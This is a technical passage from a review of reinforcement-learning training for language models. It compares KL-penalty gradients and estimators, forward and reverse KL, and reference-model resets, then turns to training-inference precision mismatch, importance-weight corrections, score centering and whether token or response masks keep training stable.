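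$$\text{full:}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{j\ge t}\ell_j\Big)\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

$$\text{token-level:}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\ell_t\,\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The log-ratios of earlier tokens drop out of the full gradient because a token cannot affect the tokens before it. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that many implementations calculate only the token-level part of this gradient.

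A two-token response shows the difference. Suppose the reference model samples A or B and then C or D, always with equal probability. The response AC earns a reward of 0.22, the other responses earn nothing, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After A, the best policy samples C about 90% of the time, which gives a next-token KL of 0.37. After B, it has the same probabilities as the reference model.

Starting with A instead of B raises the expected reward by 0.198, but it also adds 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037 to the penalty at the second token. The full gradient includes both effects and converges to a probability of 0.83 for A, as the formula for the optimum predicts. The token-level gradient omits the 0.037 and converges to 0.88, because it applies the penalty for the second token's divergence only to the choice of C and not to the earlier choice of A, which made C worth writing.

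The full penalty is also larger for longer responses, because the response's KL is a sum over its tokens. With a $\beta$ of 0.05 and an average log-ratio of 0.001 per token, the penalty is 0.05 for a 1,000-token response and 0.5 for a 10,000-token one, which is half the reward for a correct answer. GRPO removes this difference by dividing its token penalties by the length of the response.

### Estimators and where to put them

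Most trainers estimate the next-token KL from the sampled token alone, using one of three formulas. With $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for that token, they are

$$k_1=-\ln w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\ln w$$

On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the true divergence, while $k_2$ is biased. The estimator $k_3$ is attractive because it is never negative and varies less than $k_1$ when the two models are close. If the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the current policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the true divergence is 0.0050. Sampling the first token gives a $k_1$ of 0.095 and a $k_3$ of 0.0044, and sampling the second gives −0.105 and 0.0058.

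An accurate estimate of the KL does not guarantee an accurate gradient. The trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate through it. The table shows what each combination does when the responses come from the current policy.

| Estimator and placement | Multiplier on the token's gradient | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $\sum_{j\ge t}\ell_j$ | unbiased gradient of the response's KL |
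| $k_1$ in the loss | 1 | zero, so no penalty |
| $k_2$ in the loss, for the whole response | $\sum_j\ell_j$ | unbiased gradient of the response's KL |
| $k_2$ in the loss, for each token | $\ell_t$ | unbiased gradient of the next-token KL only |
| $k_3$ in the loss, for each token | $1-w_t$ | gradient of the next-token KL in the opposite direction |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $\sum_{j\ge t}k_{3,j}$ | biased for either KL |

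In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the same expected gradient as putting $k_2$ in the loss. Their proof treats the whole response as a single action. If $k_2$ is instead computed separately for each token, the gradient omits each token's effect on divergence later in the response.

GRPO normally puts $k_3$ in the loss, which pulls the policy towards the reference model. Liu and colleagues criticise this pull as lopsided. When a token has become 1,000 times as probable as in the reference model, the correct multiplier on the gradient of its log-probability is 6.9, but $k_3$ gives 0.999. When the token has become one-thousandth as probable, the correct multiplier is −6.9, but $k_3$ gives −999.

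Putting $k_3$ in the reward is worse, because it can push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probability, and the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.14 for the first token and 2.39 for the second. Training then pushes the second token's probability even further below the reference value of 0.5.

Every row of the table becomes more complicated when the responses were sampled from an earlier policy. If the penalty is in the reward, PPO multiplies it by the importance ratio along with the rest of the advantage, but implementations that put the penalty in the loss usually leave the ratio out. Even the token ratio does not fully correct the gradient of a response's KL, for the same reason that it does not fully correct the reward gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address which weights each variant needs in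 *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

### Training with different estimators

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four of these combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, with freshly generated responses of up to 1,024 tokens and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

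- With $k_1$ in the loss, training became unstable at some values of $\beta$ for Qwen and at three of the four for Llama. This term adds noise without any pull towards the reference model.
- With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$.
- With $k_3$ in the loss, training was stable.
- With $k_1$ in the reward, training was stable and final scores were higher than with $k_3$ in the loss.

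At a $\beta$ of 0.05, using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss gave Qwen average relative gains of 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. In both stable setups, a smaller $\beta$ gave higher scores.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty's unit. The version that performed better penalises each token for later divergence, but it also measures KL in the opposite direction from the other version, and the same $\beta$ can constrain the two by different amounts.

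Tang and Munos separate these effects better in a distillation experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL alone, on 7,500 MATH prompts. Among the token-level versions, the unbiased gradient steadily reduced the response's KL, while putting $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only slightly. The full gradient reduced it faster than either, and faster still when they removed the log-ratios of earlier tokens or subtracted an average computed from the other responses.

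When they instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for reward with a $\beta$ of 0.001, the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss reached similar rewards at the same KL. This may be because the model stayed close to the reference, where both directions of KL are nearly equal, or because the penalty was weak. At this $\beta$, a KL of 10 for a response lowers the reward by only 0.01.

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) add back the divergence at later tokens that GRPO leaves out. They calculate the usual group advantage, then subtract $\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\ell_j$ from it at each token $t$. The table gives pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

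| Model | No penalty | $k_3$ in the loss | Later divergence included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

Including later divergence helped most on the largest model, where the local penalty did worse than no penalty. On the middle-sized model, the local penalty was better. This experiment, like the one by Shah and colleagues, changes both the direction of the KL and its unit.

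Yao and colleagues also tried subtracting the penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation, and training collapsed on all three models. If all 16 responses to a prompt are correct, their advantages are normally zero. But if the penalty makes their rewards differ by even a thousandth, GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards and turns these differences into full-sized advantages. Shah and colleagues used a baseline that does not divide by the spread, which probably explains why a penalty in the reward worked for them.

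Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue for the token-level penalty even though it does not give the exact gradient of the objective. They think penalising each token for divergence at later tokens doesn't help reasoning models, which write long responses and have reliable rewards. The noise from summing log-ratios over a long response supports their argument. If token log-ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 10. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, this adds noise of 0.5 to a reward that is at most 1. For the 1,024-token responses in *A Comedy of Estimators*, the noise would be only 0.16.

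Their experimental evidence is weaker. Training with WARP, which penalises the response's KL, gave 10.6% accuracy across seven search tasks, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. WARP is a complete method, so parts of it other than the KL term may have caused the gap.

### Losing old behaviour or adding new behaviour

The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called reverse KL. It averages over text from the current policy, so it rises sharply when the policy generates text that the reference model rarely would. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over text from the reference model, so it rises sharply when the policy stops generating text that the reference model often would. The table shows the effect of changing the probability of one behaviour in a model with two possible behaviours.

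| Change in one behaviour's probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Old behaviour lost, from 0.5 to 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| New behaviour added, from 0.001 to 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Lambert describes the two as mode seeking and mode covering, because reverse KL lets a model concentrate on one kind of response while forward KL encourages it to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that this intuition doesn't carry over simply to training with rewards, since the reward also shapes the optimum. With a forward penalty, the best policy is

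$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example with a $\beta$ of 0.1, forward KL gives A, B and C probabilities of 5.9%, 14.1% and 80.0%. Reverse KL gave 0.02%, 28.9% and 71.1%. Forward KL therefore keeps far more of the worthless response A but less of the good response B. If two responses earn equal rewards, both penalties preserve their relative odds.

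A penalty on the whole distribution also counts improvement as divergence. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits forward KL into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)+q\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\|\pi^{+})+(1-q)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-}\|\pi^{-})$$

The first term compares the reference model's probability of answering correctly, $q$, with the current policy's, $p$. The distributions marked + cover only correct responses, and those marked − cover only incorrect ones. If accuracy rises from 20% to 90%, the first term is 1.36 even if the model keeps the same mix of correct methods. The paper's method, CoKL, penalises only changes in the mix of correct responses, so the model can become more accurate or abandon old mistakes without penalty.

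The paper also proves that a full penalty in either direction keeps the best policy from reaching perfect accuracy, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the direction. With rewards of 0 and 1, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a reference model that is right 20% of the time, the best policy is wrong 0.02% of the time under reverse KL and 7.8% of the time under forward KL. At this strength, the theorem is therefore a serious objection to forward KL but hardly matters for reverse KL.

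Experiments differ on whether forward or reverse KL gives better results. Yao and colleagues found that reverse KL worked better on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggest that forward KL kept the model's choices more varied than was useful. On search tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Zhang and Ba scored 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. When they added a term that moved probability towards less likely tokens, reverse KL reached 42.5%. So forward KL's advantage in that experiment seems to have come from keeping next-token choices varied, which a trainer can also do directly by adding such a term.

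### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

The first project to train language models on human preferences adjusted $\beta$ automatically. According to Lambert, it raised $\beta$ when the measured KL was above a chosen target and lowered $\beta$ when the KL was below that target. Developers later settled on a small fixed $\beta$, and many recipes for training on verifiable rewards now have no penalty.

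Some methods, including DAPO, remove the penalty to improve performance. Penalising distance from a fixed reference model discourages new ways of reasoning as well as bad behaviour, and it preserves the reference model's mistakes. Shah and colleagues found that scores rose as $\beta$ fell, which supports this argument. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

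The main reasons to keep the penalty are to stabilise training and reduce forgetting. Zhang and Ba found that a small positive $\beta$ was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 asynchronously on arithmetic puzzles. At asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with a $\beta$ of only 0.005, whether they used $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. Yet Yao and colleagues' three GRPO runs without a penalty did not collapse, so the need for one depends on the rest of the training setup.

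Replacing the reference model from time to time is a compromise between keeping it fixed and dropping the penalty. ProRL, a method for long training runs, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model to a more recent policy. Liu and colleagues credit this with overcoming the loss of performance that led DAPO to drop the penalty, and Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap with training that uses no penalty.

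A reset lets the policy keep moving because each stage starts from the result of the last. If training reaches the optimum before every reset, the first stage multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$, and the second multiplies them by the same factor again. After $k$ stages,

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for the original reference model with a penalty coefficient of $\beta/k$. In the three-response example, two stages with $\beta = 0.2$ produce the row for $\beta = 0.1$.

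Resetting the reference model does more than gradually weaken the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets gave better results than either using a lower $\beta$ from the start or reducing $\beta$ on a schedule to match the optimum of each stage. The paper's explanation is that each new reference model keeps the policy near a region where the learned reward was still accurate, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model does not.

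Zhang and Ba move the reference model gradually, by making its weights an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

Their best setting was an $\eta$ of 0.99 with an update every 10 training steps, so the initial weights still make up half of the average after about 690 steps. The pull towards this average can make the policy overshoot it. They show that, for slowly changing gradients, the gap between policy and average stays stable only if $\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}<1+\eta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how strongly the model's output can respond to a change in its weights.

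On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the moving average raised the mean score on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. On the search tasks, it raised GRPO's score from 31.2% to 34.8%. Also replacing $k_3$ with an estimator that covers the whole next-token distribution raised that score to 42.3%, a larger gain than the moving average gave alone. This estimator calculates forward KL exactly for the 32 most probable tokens and samples one of the others.

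A fixed penalty also remains in use. Zhang and Ba cite large training runs from 2025 that kept a KL term, including one by the makers of the Kimi models. Lambert reports that the open training codebase Open Instruct uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 in the loss.

Some systems use both a reference penalty and a limit around the rollout policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues) notes that the resulting trade-off has received little study. Late in a run, the penalty may pull a token's probability back towards the original model's while the clip limits how fast it can return.

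Resetting the reference model removes the cap on total change that a fixed one provides. After enough resets, the reward can move the policy any distance from the original model, even if each stage stays close to the previous one. A fixed reference model limits how far the policy moves but, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, not in which direction. Behaviour can therefore change harmfully even when the KL is small, and a large KL can come mostly from correct answers that the original model rarely gave.

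## Removing the mismatch instead of changing the limit

Every limit around the rollout policy deals with a difference between the policy that generated the text and the policy that learns from it. Some researchers would rather remove that difference. If the inference and training engines gave identical probabilities and the trainer took one gradient step on each new batch, every importance ratio would equal 1 when the trainer computed the gradient. None of the clips and masks described so far would then remove anything, whether they applied to tokens, next-token distributions or whole responses. On this view, most instability comes from old data and mismatched engines, and the unit of the limit matters little once developers fix both.

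### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. BF16, the 16-bit format that most developers use for training, cannot represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and so does adding another 0.003 to that result. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the disagreement between engines to this coarse rounding.

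The engines add numbers in different orders because an inference engine generates one token at a time, while a training engine processes all positions of a response in parallel. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) explain in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that even identical low-level programs, called kernels, can receive inputs of different shapes and change their order of addition. Separate codebases introduce further differences, including bugs that are hard to detect.

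These differences can change which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. With the same weights and the same prefix, ending in "The problem states", the most likely next token was "that" in the inference engine and a colon followed by a blank line in the training engine.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models amplify small errors because each expert is either chosen or not. If two experts score 0.1251 and 0.1250 for the last available place, a rounding error of 0.0002 can swap them. Zheng and colleagues add that policy lag has the same effect, since an update can change which experts are chosen as well as the weights inside them.

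### Matching the engines exactly

The zero-mismatch study also tested whether engine differences alone can make training collapse. Its inference engine, VeXact, shares model code with the training engine and uses batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition fixed however many responses the engine processes at once. As a result, the two engines produce bitwise identical probabilities.

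The study compared VeXact with vLLM, a standard inference engine, using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method with no clip, and taking one training step per batch. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter MoE model improved until about step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. This is strong evidence that training can be stable without a limit when the engines match and the data are fresh.

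GRPO with several steps per batch gave a similar result on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With matched engines, training reward stayed around 0.93. When vLLM generated the samples and the training engine recomputed the old probabilities, reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. Computing the ratio from the probabilities vLLM recorded avoided the final collapse, but reward still fell to about 0.4.

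An accurate ratio was not enough, apparently because the gradient still came from the training engine. An update can raise a token's probability in that engine without raising it in the engine that generates text. In the first ten steps of a separate run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

Marek and Ryabinin note that the batch-invariant kernels used for exact matching take extensive engineering and use graphics processors less efficiently. These kernels also do not reduce policy lag.

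### Higher precision

Changing the number format is much simpler. BF16 and FP16 both have 16 bits, but BF16 uses 7 of them for the fraction and FP16 uses 10, so FP16 is eight times as precise. In the example above, both orders of addition give 1.0059 in FP16. But FP16 cannot store numbers above about 66,000, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. To prevent this rounding, trainers multiply the loss by a large factor and divide the gradients by the same factor before the update.

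Qi and colleagues compared the formats on the 1,460 solvable problems that the DPPO team later reused. They sampled 40 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and kept the problems it solved 20% to 80% of the time. Each batch contained 8 responses to each of 64 problems, and the trainer took four gradient steps per batch.

In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. GRPO with a token-level correction for engine differences collapsed sooner than GSPO did. Only one BF16 method did not collapse, and it masked whole responses based on the product of their token ratios. It learned slowly and reached 95%, compared with 99% for training in FP16. On AIME 2024, it scored 34% and FP16 training scored 39%.

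In FP16, even an importance-weighted policy gradient without a clip or mask trained stably, and the differences between algorithms became "almost indistinguishable". The algorithms included GRPO, which clips tokens, and GSPO, which clips responses. This is the most direct support for the claim that the unit stops mattering once the engines agree. But every method approached 100% on the test, which left little room for differences to show, and the methods differed in their importance weights as well as in the unit they clip.

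FP16 also stabilised larger runs, including runs of three algorithms on a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that values in very large models may exceed FP16's range, and that developers may prefer 8-bit numbers for speed. Keeping BF16 for training and running inference in 32 bits was also stable, but inference took nearly three times as long.

### Routing replay

For MoE models, trainers can also use routing replay, which stores one engine's choice of experts and reuses it during training. Zheng and colleagues distinguish two versions. Vanilla replay stores the experts that the training engine chose with the old weights and reuses them at every step on the batch, which reduces the effect of policy lag. Rollout replay stores the inference engine's choices instead, so both engines use the same experts. This reduces the effects of both policy lag and engine differences.

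Replay makes the ratios smoother but changes the model that the trainer optimises. If the current weights would send a token to expert 7 but the stored record lists expert 12, the gradient improves a model that uses expert 12, even though the deployed model will use expert 7. Vanilla replay avoids this bias at the first step on a batch because the weights have not changed yet, but rollout replay can introduce it at that step.

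Zheng and colleagues found that a plain policy gradient with importance weights was the most stable method when they took one step per batch, but they needed both clipping and replay when they took several. Keeping the experts fixed therefore did not remove the need for a limit when the data were old. DPPO outperformed competitors that used replay, which suggests that a good limit can provide some of replay's benefit.

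### Truncated importance weights

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) leaves the engines as they are and corrects the gradient. In the version that Feng Yao and colleagues proposed for GRPO in 2025, the trainer multiplies each token's usual gradient by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)},\,C\right)$$

The fraction is the engine factor from the first section, and $C$ is a cap, typically 2 or 3. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the inference engine gives it 0.01, the correct weight is 40, but a cap of 2 reduces it to 2. The cap prevents one token from dominating the batch, but it also biases the estimate because it lowers only the large weights.

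On the 1,460 problems, adding TIS to GRPO raised peak accuracy from 73% to 82% in one framework and from 84% to 88% in the other, but training still collapsed. Even without a cap, a token-level weight does not correct the frequency of prefixes, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin offer an explanation of why small engine differences do so much damage. In statistics, the gradient of a log-probability is called a score. Write $g$ for a token's score under the current policy and $\bar g$ for its average over tokens from the rollout policy $\mu$. After any prefix, the average update splits into two parts:

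$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,g]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\bar g}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(R,g)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The signal depends on which tokens led to higher rewards, while the drift term in the gradient depends only on the average reward. When the policies match, $\bar g$ is zero, so the drift disappears.

Suppose the inference engine samples A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, while the training engine gives each a probability of 0.5. Both earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The gradient for A's logit, the number that the model converts into A's probability, is 0.5 when A is sampled and −0.5 when B is sampled. Its average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training makes A more likely. The trainer then copies the new weights to the inference engine, which again samples A too often, so the error repeats each round from the updated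 weights.

This feedback may explain why models can learn safely from another model's text, even though that text differs from their own far more than the inference engine's does. A fixed teacher gives the model a target that stays the same throughout training, while an inference engine that receives every update changes with the model.

Score centering subtracts $\bar g$ from every score. In the example, the gradients become 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, and their average is zero. Exact importance weights of 5/6 and 5/4 would also remove the drift, but capping the weights at 1.1 would leave a drift of 0.03. Subtracting the group's average reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because some prefixes lead to correct answers more often than others and so have a positive expected advantage.

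The unit of the importance weight still affects whether score centering helps. Han and Hu show that centering adds nothing when the trainer uses response-level weights and a group-average baseline. With token-level weights, the same baseline generally leaves a bias once the trainer caps or masks the ratios, and centering removes that bias.

Calculating $\bar g$ exactly requires the whole next-token distribution from the inference engine. Storing this for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin instead store the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and use the training engine's rescaled probabilities for the rest. This worked as well as the full calculation and added less than 1% to running time.

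The method was tested by training a 30-billion-parameter MoE model while making the inference engine less and less precise. Every correction was applied to the same objective, with one step per batch.

- With 8-bit floating-point inference, even an uncorrected policy gradient trained stably and reached 58% training accuracy.
- When they reduced the stored attention data to 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps. Score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%.
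- With 8-bit integers and 4-bit attention data, score centering reached 30% and TIS 12%. Every other method finished below 5%.

PPO's token clip, DPPO and GSPO were among the methods that failed in the last setting, so changing the unit of the limit did not prevent the failure. However, Marek and Ryabinin used default thresholds, ran most of these methods only once and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. They deliberately made the mismatch severe to stand in for a milder mismatch over a much longer run.

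A limit was more useful against policy lag than against errors from the inference engine. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, PPO and DAPO kept training without collapsing when the engine received new weights only every 64 steps, but they collapsed when it used 8-bit integers. Clipping suits gradual policy changes, while an engine error can be large from the first step. Score centering combined with truncated or masked importance weights did best in the test with old model weights.

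Developers already combine centering with other methods. Lambert's textbook presents it as an addition to TIS. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), Lambert cites Tinker's StableReinforce and Ripple-65B as examples of industry adoption. *s$^3$* (2026) trains groups of cooperating models with 8-bit inference and a lag of at most four updates. It masks tokens with extreme ratios and centers the scores. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a token-level KL penalty measured from the rollout policy, which reintroduces a limit.

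### Fresh batches

Matching the engines does not help with data from an older policy. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists separate remedies for this problem, such as reweighting old responses or lowering the learning rate when a few responses carry most of the weight. Trainers can also use each batch for only one update.

Hu and colleagues compared two FlashREINFORCE training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. One run collected 128 responses for each update. The other collected 512 from one version of the model and split them into four sequential minibatches, so by the last three, the model had already changed one to three times since generating the responses. Both runs used 102,400 responses, 800 updates, and the same weights and limit. The run with fresh batches averaged 28.45% on three mathematics benchmarks,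 compared with 26.80% for the other. Fresher data therefore helped even with a limit in place, though 1.65 points is a modest gap for a single comparison.

### Training without a limit

The strongest evidence against relying on these remedies alone comes from the DPPO paper by Qi and colleagues, the same seven researchers who wrote the FP16 study. They tested whether training still needs a limit on policy updates when learning rates as low as 10⁻⁶ already keep each update small. They used the same model and 1,460 problems as before, again with four gradient steps per batch, but kept BF16 to expose differences between algorithms.

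A policy gradient with token weights but no limit learned at first, while the gap between the engines slowly widened, and then its reward collapsed. The reward also collapsed for a version with weights capped at 3, which is essentially CISPO. DPPO kept the gap small throughout.

MiniRL also collapsed, even though it clips tokens. Its clip uses recomputed probabilities, and DPPO collapsed too when it used that reference. Suppose a token in a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 in the inference engine and 0.3 in the training engine, with identical weights. At the first step, the token's ratio to the recomputed policy is 1, so MiniRL lowers its probability further. DPPO masks the token when the rollout policy is its reference, because the probability has already fallen by 0.6.

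Capping the weights at 3 made both the policy gradient without a limit and MiniRL collapse sooner and reach much lower rewards. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap mainly weakens the gradients of rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. These results are consistent with the gains from adding TIS to GRPO, since a capped correction can be better than none but worse than an uncapped one. They are harder to reconcile with Marek and Ryabinin's finding that TIS beat uncapped weights under heavy rounding. The cap may hurt more when the trainer takes several steps on long responses, as in the DPPO tests.

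Together, the two studies by Qi and colleagues suggest that a limit and higher precision can partly substitute for each other. Without a limit, training collapsed in BF16 and succeeded in FP16. The comparison is not exact, because the FP16 run used response-level weights and the BF16 run used token-level ones.

Hu and colleagues also trained the same model on the same problems with and without a limit, with a lag of about four updates. Both runs used token weights and took one step per batch. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025.

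| Updates | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 25.7% | 25.8% |
| 2,048 | 29.2% | 27.2% |
| 3,072 | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| 3,968 | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| 4,992 | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| about 5,900 | 33.7% | 30.6% |

Without the limit, accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 updates but did not collapse. The gap averaged 1.9 points over the seven measurements after update 5,000, and the final gap, 3.1 points, was the largest of these. A 30-billion-parameter MoE model also trained for 1,000 updates at a lag of eight without a limit or routing replay. It averaged 64.0% on three benchmarks, against 66.5% with the limit.

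These runs show that DPPO's finding does not hold in every setup. Removing the limit caused collapse in one setup and a lower plateau in the other, even though the model, the problems and the use of token weights were the same. The number of steps per batch is a likely reason for the difference, but the batch size and the way the loss was averaged also differed.

### An experiment that could settle the question

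None of these experiments varies only the unit of the limit while the engines match exactly. An engine like VeXact would make such an experiment possible. Researchers would keep the importance weights, the averaging and the reference policy the same, and apply the limit to tokens, next-token distributions or whole responses. They would tune each threshold with equal effort and repeat each run, on problems hard enough that no method approaches a perfect score.

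The comparison should start with zero policy lag, where all the limits are inactive. Any difference between the runs would then be chance, and a collapse would mean that something other than lag or engine mismatch can destabilise training. Researchers could then raise the lag to one, four and eight updates with the engines still matched. If training remained equally stable with every unit, the choice of unit would matter mostly as a way to limit the effects of engine errors. If training became unstable with some units as the lag grew, the choice would matter even with matched engines, and better arithmetic would not remove the need for a well-chosen limit.

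## Which unit keeps training stable and text coherent

Researchers can learn about the unit of the limit by changing it and keeping most other settings fixed, even if the engines aren't perfectly matched. A few teams have done this, with conflicting results.

### What collapse looks like

A run has collapsed when its training reward falls and does not recover. The text usually deteriorates too, and a change in entropy is a common sign of this. An entropy of $H$, in natural logarithms, corresponds to a choice among $e^H$ equally likely tokens. In one run by Hu and colleagues, entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6, the equivalent of going from about 1.4 such tokens to about 270. A model that uncertain at an average step writes nonsense. Entropy can also fall towards zero, in which case the model keeps producing nearly the same answer.

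Responses may instead grow until they hit the length limit, or the model may stop writing valid tool calls. Reward can be slow to fall when this happens. In another of Hu and colleagues' runs, the share of responses cut off at the limit more than doubled, to 45.3%, while reward fell only from 0.430 to 0.403. The experiments below do not measure coherence directly, so conclusions about it rest on entropy, length and tool use.

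### One threshold on responses and on tokens

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether to limit updates by response or by token. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B twice, both times measuring change with binary KL and using a threshold of 0.001. One run discarded each response whose average KL exceeded the threshold, and the other masked each token whose KL exceeded it.

| What the mask removes | Updates | AMC23 accuracy, peak to last | Training reward | Outcome |
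|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 2,160 | 55.6% to 53.1% | 0.23 at the end | stable |
| Single tokens | 1,237 | 51.9% to 26.3% | fell from 0.18 to 0.01 | collapsed |

Entropy reached 5.6 in the run that masked tokens. Hu and colleagues attribute this to prefixes that the token mask leaves in place, even though the current policy might no longer generate them.

But the same threshold is much stricter when applied to each token than to a response's average. In a different run by the team, the average binary KL was about 0.0007 per token. Suppose a response has that average because 98% of its tokens are unchanged and the other 2% each have a binary KL of 0.035. The response passes, but a token mask removes every token whose probability has changed. A token that starts at a probability of 0.500 fails once it reaches about 0.522. The token mask therefore intervenes much more often than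 the response mask, so the experiment compares different frequencies of intervention as well as different units.

### Blocking half a percent of token updates

Qi and colleagues started with a method that they knew would collapse, a policy gradient with token weights and no limit, and looked for the smallest mask that would stabilise it. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 1,460 solvable problems from their other stability tests. Their mask acts only on responses with a negative advantage, and only on tokens whose probability has fallen by at least 0.5 since generation:

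$$M_t=0\quad\text{if}\quad\hat A_t<0\ \text{ and }\ \mu(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\ge 0.5$$

A token can fail this test only if the rollout policy gave it a probability of at least 0.5. At most 0.5% of updates were this large, yet blocking them was enough to keep training stable. Training still collapsed when Qi and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8, or kept it at 0.5 but measured the fall in probability from the recomputed policy. They suggest that lowering the probability of a likely token can damage what the model has already learned.

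Reward became more erratic as the share of these large updates rose. That correlation could mean that a failing model makes larger updates. Masking the updates prevented the failure, which is better evidence that they caused it.

Both teams' token masks left the rest of the response in the update, so the prefixes that Hu and colleagues blame were present in both experiments. Since only one of the two runs collapsed, such prefixes cannot be sufficient to cause collapse. Differences between the masks offer a better explanation:

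- **Strictness.** By Pinsker's inequality, a token whose probability falls by 0.5 has a binary KL of at least 0.5, which is 500 times Hu and colleagues' threshold. DPPO's binary KL version, which usually has a threshold of 0.05, also trained stably on the 1,460 problems.
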